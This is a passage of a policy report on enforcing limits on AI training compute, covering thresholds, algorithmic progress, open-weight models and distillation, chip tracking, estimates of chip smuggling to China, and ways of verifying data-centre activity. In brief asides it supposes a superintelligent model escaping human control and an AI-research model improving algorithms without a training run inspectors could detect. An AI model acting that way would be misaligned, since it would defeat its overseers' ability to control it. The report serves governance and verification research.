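| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for the developer | 3,250 | $100 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Reporting and other duties | 32,500 | $1 billion |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban, with monitoring from 10^22 | 325 | $10 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | 3,250 | $100 million |
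| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Ban, with licences from 10^25 | 325,000 | $10 billion |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban, with licences from 10^25 | 325,000 | $10 billion |

A lower limit on training compute keeps lawful developers further from danger, but more people have the means to break it. Only a rich state or one of the largest companies could exceed 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, while anyone who can obtain $10 million worth of chips could exceed a limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. It is slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24.

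Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti's cap of 10^19 FLOP per second is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, which in practice would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, which would cut this to about nine and a half months. A speed limit gives inspectors time, which a limit on total compute doesn't do by itself.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

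If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. With a threefold yearly gain, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP now will need about 10^24 in two years. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would then allow runs with up to roughly ten times the compute required.

Most estimates of the yearly gain are at least that high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several of them. It cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. It also cites the falling price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the effect of better hardware is removed, the price data imply a 3.2-fold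 gain each year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

Other researchers think progress is much faster. Ho's best guess, including post-training (any further training after the long initial run, called pre-training), is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. It also found a median of about tenfold, but individual cases ranged from 2 to 400, and the researchers called the method quite unreliable. The highest estimate is still the MIRI team's 60-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a trend for each level of capability and averaged the trends with weights the author chose himself. The median trend was 16-fold.

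| Yearly gain | Time for a 10^25 capability to need only 10^24 | Time until 16 H100s could train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.3 years |

The figures differ partly because they cover different things. The lower ones mostly describe pre-training, while the higher ones also include some gains from post-training and may include models that learned from other models' outputs. A rogue project could use all of these, so the higher figures may be closer to what enforcers would face. But they rest on few data points, and developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests. If an agency planned for threefold progress and the actual rate was tenfold, it would have one year where it expected two.

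Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about 7.2-fold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of progress at a threefold annual rate, and a treaty authority might have little warning of the next jump. Hardware is improving too, and Pilz and colleagues report that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with algorithms that improve threefold a year, this would cut the price of a given capability more than fourfold a year.

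Small projects may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers with an older design. At the performance of a small transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the tested improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about eight, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade. Most of the benefit appeared only in larger runs. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, but extrapolating them to 10^23 gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. The 16 unmonitored H100s would reach half of 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, which is a large project by the standards of these experiments, so enforcers could not count on its gains being small.

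*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that under a freeze on compute, capability would eventually stagnate if new algorithms mainly help large runs. But researchers working under a lasting, binding limit would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly using broad capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than its predecessors, the panel would adjust the threshold. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without parliament's full approval. Under Scher's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the agreement of the United States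 and China.

Each reduction keeps the rule aimed at the same capability but makes it harder to enforce, because more people own enough chips to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that newer chips fit the same compute into a smaller building, and that training methods that need less communication between chips could spread a run over several sites.

### The compliant frontier moves too

Better algorithms also help developers who obey the rules. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance so that more people can reach it, from a performance effect, which raises what a given investment can achieve. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. A medium-sized firm follows, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the large company has much more capable models.

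Because of this lead, the large company discovers dangerous capabilities first and can use its better models to prepare defences before others catch up. For example, it could find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers had a model able to exploit them.

But the argument assumes that the leaders are free to advance. A licensing system could allow that, and a rogue project would then have to catch up with developers who were still improving their systems. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would deliberately stop compliant developers from advancing. Any progress by a rogue project would then narrow the gap, and a project that kept going would eventually take the lead. Supporters of a halt give up the protection of a lead because they think maintaining it would end in disaster.

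A lead gives little protection against some dangers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, though a company with more chips could still run more copies of its model for defence. And if a superintelligent model escaped human control, a slightly better model elsewhere might not be able to stop it. In such cases, safety depends on whether anyone reaches the dangerous level at all. For ordinary cybercrime, however, it might be enough to keep offenders a year behind the defenders.

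### Starting from someone else's model

The calculations so far are for a rogue project that trains its model from scratch. A project that has the file of a trained model's numbers, called parameters or weights, can skip the training run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

The developers of open-weight models publish this file, and their best models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

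The lag looks longer on some tests. Open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, or by four to seven months, according to a British government institute cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A comparison posted on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the longer gap may be more realistic. Even so, someone who downloads the best open-weight model starts less than a year behind the frontier and pays nothing for the training.

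No authority can recall published weights. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using existing models, including some of the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. By Barnett's figures, the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty could hold such a model. A rule meant to keep a capability out of private hands therefore has to take effect before anyone publishes a model with that capability.

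Banning publication would also prevent lawful uses. When intruders attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reported. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

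A rogue project could steal a newer model than any that developers have published. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among the possible thieves. The owner of a stolen chip can notice that it is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Training also produces many copies on different machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Rivals therefore could not confirm a government's claim to have destroyed a forbidden model, even if it was true. The main protection is to prevent theft through good security at the laboratories.

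Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Developers use this standard, lawful technique to make cheaper versions of their own models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Competitors can use it too. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it is not a neutral source. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

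Anthropic has responded by building systems that detect suspicious patterns of use, checking some types of account more strictly and sharing information with other developers and the authorities. It is also trying to make its models' outputs less useful for training. Developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, these measures and tighter rules on renting chips could widen Chinese models' lag to an estimated nine months.

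Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Ho points out that it lets developers match existing capabilities with less compute, but doesn't let them reach higher ones with the same compute. If a rule kept every lawful model below the dangerous level, a project that relied on distillation would have nothing dangerous to copy. But if licensed developers were allowed to exceed that level and sell access to the public, their services could help rogue projects exceed it too.

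### Later training and heavier inference

A limit on training compute works best if larger training runs produce more capable models, which is no longer always true. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Judged by compute alone, GPT-4.5 would have seemed more dangerous, even though it is less capable. Outsiders can't measure the shift toward post-training well, because AI companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

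Scher and colleagues count post-training as training and set a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for changes to models that existed before the treaty. A cluster of 16 H100s would reach that limit in about six months at 40 per cent of peak speed. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however much compute it uses. This would cover changes that use little compute but greatly increase capabilities, but someone would have to judge whether a capability had increased, which is harder than checking how much compute was used.

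Specialised models can also stay far below every threshold. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the lowest monitoring limit in the table. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could contribute to weapons, so rules to prevent this can't rely on training compute alone.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. A training threshold does not count this inference. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if it could make a permitted model dangerous, though the heaviest uses might need large clusters that are already under supervision. A limit on cluster size helps because it applies whatever the chips are doing. It would help less against a model that could do AI research and run on a few chips. Such a model could develop better algorithms,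 and so reduce the compute needed for its successor, without any training run for inspectors to find.

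## Tracking chips from factory to data centre

Governments start with a bigger advantage in controlling new chips than in any other enforcement task, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The United States has used that advantage against China since October 2022, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

### Where the supply chain narrows

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the logic and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. The last step, advanced packaging, joins logic and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates packaging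 too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or quality.

Governments could count chips at any of these steps. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If breaking the rules came to need so little compute that simpler chips were enough, a secret factory would become feasible, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

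All these companies are based in the United States or in places friendly to it. The US government can therefore restrict China's supply of chips without a treaty, and China has little reason to see the bottleneck as neutral.

### The route of a single chip

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the authorities track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility. Parts of such a system already exist in export law, and researchers have suggested others.

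The chip starts as one of roughly 60 on its wafer. Inspectors at the factory would count the wafers going in, the working chips coming out and the defective chips discarded, and the figures would have to agree. US law already makes chip factories do some checking themselves, because they must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless there are grounds to conclude otherwise. A November 2026 rule narrowed those grounds, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

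Packaging provides a separate way to count chips. Each H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so memory makers' sales figures set an upper limit on how many chips anyone can have assembled. If a factory under-reported its output, its figures would not match those of its suppliers, most of which are in another country.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes two ways to check customers before a sale, both of which exporters could introduce within about a year. Exporters can search company filings for links to owners who face restrictions, and they can compare the customer's stated use of the chips with its actual business. Either check can prevent a bad sale, but neither shows what happens to the chips afterwards.

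A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, its owner and the building where it runs. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a step towards one. Exporters and owners would have to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, whenever a controlled chip crossed a border or changed hands. Without a registry, outsiders have to piece ownership together from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them.

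Someone has to confirm that the chip has arrived. On-site inspection works well but takes a lot of labour, so Avellar would save it for high-risk exports. Inspectors could instead direct a video tour remotely, which is cheaper but easier to fake. BIS staff, the exporter or an independent auditor could do the checking. Avellar favours a large role for companies because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, but an exporter that inspects its own customers has an incentive to overlook problems.

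A chip can change hands several times in its working life. Koopmanschap and Barten would forbid by default any transfer out of the control regime. For sales within it, the seller should remain responsible in the registry until the new site confirms delivery. Otherwise, chips could go missing between sites while both sites' records looked honest. An inspector or auditor would also need to witness the destruction of scrapped chips, because if owners could simply report chips as scrapped, inspectors would slowly lose count of how many exist.

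### Checking where a chip is

Entries in a chip registry are unverified claims, and inspectors can't visit every rack each week to check them. Location verification would use the chip itself to provide evidence of where it is. It is a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or limits its use, and it relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

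A trusted server at a known place, which Avellar calls a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce, using a secret key stored in its hardware. If the message contains a fresh random number, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server measures how long the answer takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

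maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. The real distance is even smaller, since signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space and the chip needs time to compute its signature. With several landmarks, each delay limits the chip to a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

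A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near, but a slow one could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. To address this, CNAS would require owners to prove periodically that their chips were outside China as a condition of importing them. The method is weaker near a border. For a data centre 100 kilometres from China, the exchange would have to take less than 0.67 milliseconds to rule China out, and the chip's processing alone might take that long.

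Avellar notes that the method shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that is switched off cannot respond, and an enforcer cannot tell remotely whether it is off or faulty, so the enforcer would have to treat long silences as a reason to inspect. Avellar suggests using delay measurements as a first filter, with video or on-site inspections when something looks odd. The result also depends on how well the hardware protects the secret key. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is computing or who is using it.

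The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring in advanced AI chips that leave the country. Manufacturers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two related measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

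Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt Nvidia software that can track the location of processors for US government audits. This makes the technical objection hard to maintain. But the requirement covers only one type of customer, and it can't recover chips that are already missing.

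In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected because of their information and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House.

### How many chips leaked to China

The best evidence on how well chip controls work comes from the American restrictions on China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how many restricted chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, roughly a third of China's, and about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

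Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that 25 per cent of diversion comes to light, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This means multiplying the known volume by four at 25 per cent and by ten at 10 per cent. The resulting estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

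The assumed detection rate of 25 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it on the rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, 33 per cent. It argues that detection should be more likely than for drugs because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is plausible, but the rate is inferred by analogy rather than measured. Two of the known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, so one more discovery of that size, or the collapse of one allegation, would change the estimate a great deal.

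The resale estimate starts with China's market for smuggled chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, and for most of the period between about 200 and 12,000 chips per seller. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI thinks this market handles about 82 per cent of the trade, so it raised the estimate to include buyers who bypass the market. The result for both years together is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

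The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on diversion. Epoch AI acknowledges that its averaging method raises the median and narrows the interval. The true uncertainty may be larger than the published range, especially since both estimates rely partly on the same press reports.

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended that work to the end of 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents with 90 per cent intervals, using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS chip count.

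| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total to the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's medians are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest chips. The rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. Still, even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval is a very large number of chips.

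### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The American company Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department indicted several employees and arrested an executive, accusing the employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025, but also alleged that most of the servers the intermediary ordered in the scheme were diverted there. The allegations were unproven when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026.

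Prosecutors also said that the intermediary had no capacity to store or use so many servers, which a check on the customer's premises should reveal. BIS put a hold on shipments to this buyer, but the indictment came long afterwards.

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore. By late 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites showed the equivalent of only about 86,000. A registry that compared deliveries with installations would automatically flag the difference of 50,000. This gap does not prove that the missing chips went to China, and under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none did.

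The US government was slow to act on its suspicions. The Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected it together with the Singaporean police. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, only on 23 November 2026. That was 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

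The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reported. The criminal investigation continues. Alibaba, which owns one of the other blacklisted companies, denies that its subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

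Experts also disagree about whether the blacklisting matters. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that it would have essentially no effect, because the Commerce Department left out a designation that would have extended the listing to goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed therefore already needs a licence for them, and the listing means officials will refuse it by default. The reply seems right for the most powerful chips, but the omission could matter for weaker ones.

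American prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to the joint statement. But indictments come after the chips have moved, and a training run using those chips could finish long before a trial.

### How much the leak says about a treaty

The leak is alarming when measured against the proposed limits on training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 325,000 H100s 90 days, so 660,000 in one cluster would take about six weeks. The world has some 20 million H100-equivalents, so if a tracking system lost one in 62, somebody who gathered all the missing chips in one place could violate that limit in 90 days. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, losing one in 62,000 would be enough. No customs service has tracked valuable goods that reliably, so a treaty with such a low threshold cannot depend on chip tracking alone.

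However, many sellers have delivered the smuggled chips to many buyers, often in batches of a few hundred. ChinaTalk adds that it is unclear how well the chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them. A covert project would have to gather them and keep them running without Nvidia's help.

The American controls are also a poor guide to how a treaty enforced by both sides would work. China never agreed to them, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. CNAS found 132 listings in a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces. If China joined a treaty and intended to comply, its police could close that market and its customs officers could search for incoming chips. Smuggling would continue, but smugglers would have to hide from the authorities at both ends of the route.

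The US government has not tried very hard to stop chip smuggling either. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably earned about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. No rule required checks on the chips' location, and no registry tracked them abroad. The administration has since asked Congress for $450 million for all of BIS in 2027, but Avellar doubts that this would be enough.

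American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and smuggling surged in between. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is nearly twice as many as Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered to China in two years. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

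All this suggests that a treaty with willing members would lose much less than 3 per cent of chips to smuggling, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen if a member cheated. A government that signed and then wanted chips for a covert project could deliberately leave its border open. Its position would resemble China's today, where the state does nothing to stop the trade and foreign authorities notice only part of it, and late. The smuggling estimates are a reasonable guide to that case, though they may be too low, because today's smugglers work without a state's help as far as anyone has shown. Better tracking in exporting countries would still reduce the flow, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere.

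### Renting chips abroad

A company can use chips it doesn't own. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centres outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than either ChinaTalk's or Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, and most of this access was apparently legal.

The practice of renting chips grew out of a gap in the rules. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The regulation didn't expressly mention renting. It appeared that Chinese companies could rent time on the best chips, which they could not buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became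 some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of communication delays over long distances. This is probably wrong, because training needs very fast links between the chips in a cluster, but not between the cluster and the engineers running it. US Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

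A rented chip stays at its registered location, so location verification can't help here and the enforcer needs to know who the customer is. A US regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to provide this information. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

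A "significant volume" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and about 13 months to complete one of 10^25. The rule would therefore hinder large training runs, but a customer just under the limit could break the strictest proposed treaty without needing a licence. The limit applies to each data centre, or each group of linked ones, and does not cap a company's total.

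Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, and exporters must keep records of those checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if a data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so at least one of the five countries is starting to collect the data a registry would need.

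A court could conclude that BIS never had the power to impose the rule. BIS claims that its 2023 regulation already prohibited such rentals. But *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it the missing authority. Congress may settle the matter before a court does, because the AI Overwatch Act, another of the measures attached to the defence bill, also targets remote access to advanced chips by Chinese AI companies.

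Rented chips are still easier to control than smuggled ones, because they sit in known buildings and belong to companies that keep billing records. The owner's government can end a rental by ordering the company to close the customer's account, without having to find the chips first.

### Chips made in China

Export controls and foreign registries do not cover chips that China makes for itself. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), about half of the capacity it counted inside China. Huawei accounted for around 700,000, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms for the rest. These figures are based on the chips' advertised speeds, which ChinaTalk doubts they always reach.

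Some of this production still depended on the foreign bottleneck. CNAS lists TSMC, along with China's SMIC, among the makers of Huawei's AI chips, and US authorities were investigating TSMC's role in 2025. If the most important factory in the supply chain produced restricted chips, then checks at the factory failed there too, even though TSMC had strong commercial reasons to obey the rule.

Chinese factories still buy foreign machines. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. The Match Act, also attached to the defence bill, would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). An earlier version would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service restricted machines already in China, but Congress has softened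 the act to let them do so with permission.

Tighter equipment controls would probably slow Chinese chip production for some years, but they would also give China a stronger reason to develop its own machines. If it succeeds, the bottleneck that makes chip tracking attractive will no longer cover one of the two countries that matter most. Supporters of a treaty therefore have a reason to reach one while the supply chain is still narrow.

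Under a treaty that included China, inspectors would have to count chips at Chinese factories, as in Taiwan. If tracking failed there, the fallback of halting production would need the Chinese government's consent. Inspectors would also need past production records to know how many chips China should have. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of domestic production differ by 540,000 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than two months.

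## Checking what declared data centres compute

Chip tracking can establish that a particular building holds 10,000 H100s, but not whether they are running a model for customers or training a banned one. At a declared data centre, which is one the operator has reported to the verifying authority, inspectors must check whether the operator's account of the chips' work is true and whether it covers nearly all of that work. A truthful account of only half the work could leave out a violation.

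### A training record that inspectors can re-run

Many later proposals build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit put forward in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme takes advantage of the way training works. A developer starts with random weights and changes them in a long series of small steps:

new weights = old weights + adjustment calculated from the next batch of data

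Anyone who has a model's weights from one point in training, the code, and the data batches that came next can repeat that stretch of training and check whether it produces the weights the developer recorded, without repeating the whole run. Jia and colleagues used the same property in 2021 to certify that a model came from a particular training process.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the inspections that Shavit based on this idea. Firmware, the low-level software inside a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights and compute the snapshot's hash, a short string of digits. Anyone with the snapshot can recompute the hash, and changing a single weight produces a different hash, but nobody can recover the weights from the hash. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random and read their logs. The developer would have to produce a training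 record that accounts for those logs, and inspectors would re-run parts of the recorded training on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

The scheme needs firmware that a determined government can't secretly replace and a neutral cluster that neither side can corrupt. It also needs a test that no invented record can pass, and Shavit left that test for future work.

### Six layers of verification

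*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle detect a violation without the others, which is meant to avoid reliance on any one component.

| Layer | What it observes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that the chips process | Chips that neither their maker nor their owner can secretly alter |
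| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or racks | Devices that both sides have examined, and a way to match the traffic to the declared work |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | A good estimate of how much computing a reading implies, and trusted chips for re-running declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Staff who know enough and dare to speak |
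| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Accomplices who can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Access that the other state tries to deny, and third countries' trust in the findings |

The team designed these layers for large projects, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Sensor errors could hide much smaller violations. The layers are therefore better suited to a limit of at least 10^25 FLOP than to the 10^24 limit in Scher's draft treaty, which 325 H100s could exceed in 90 days.

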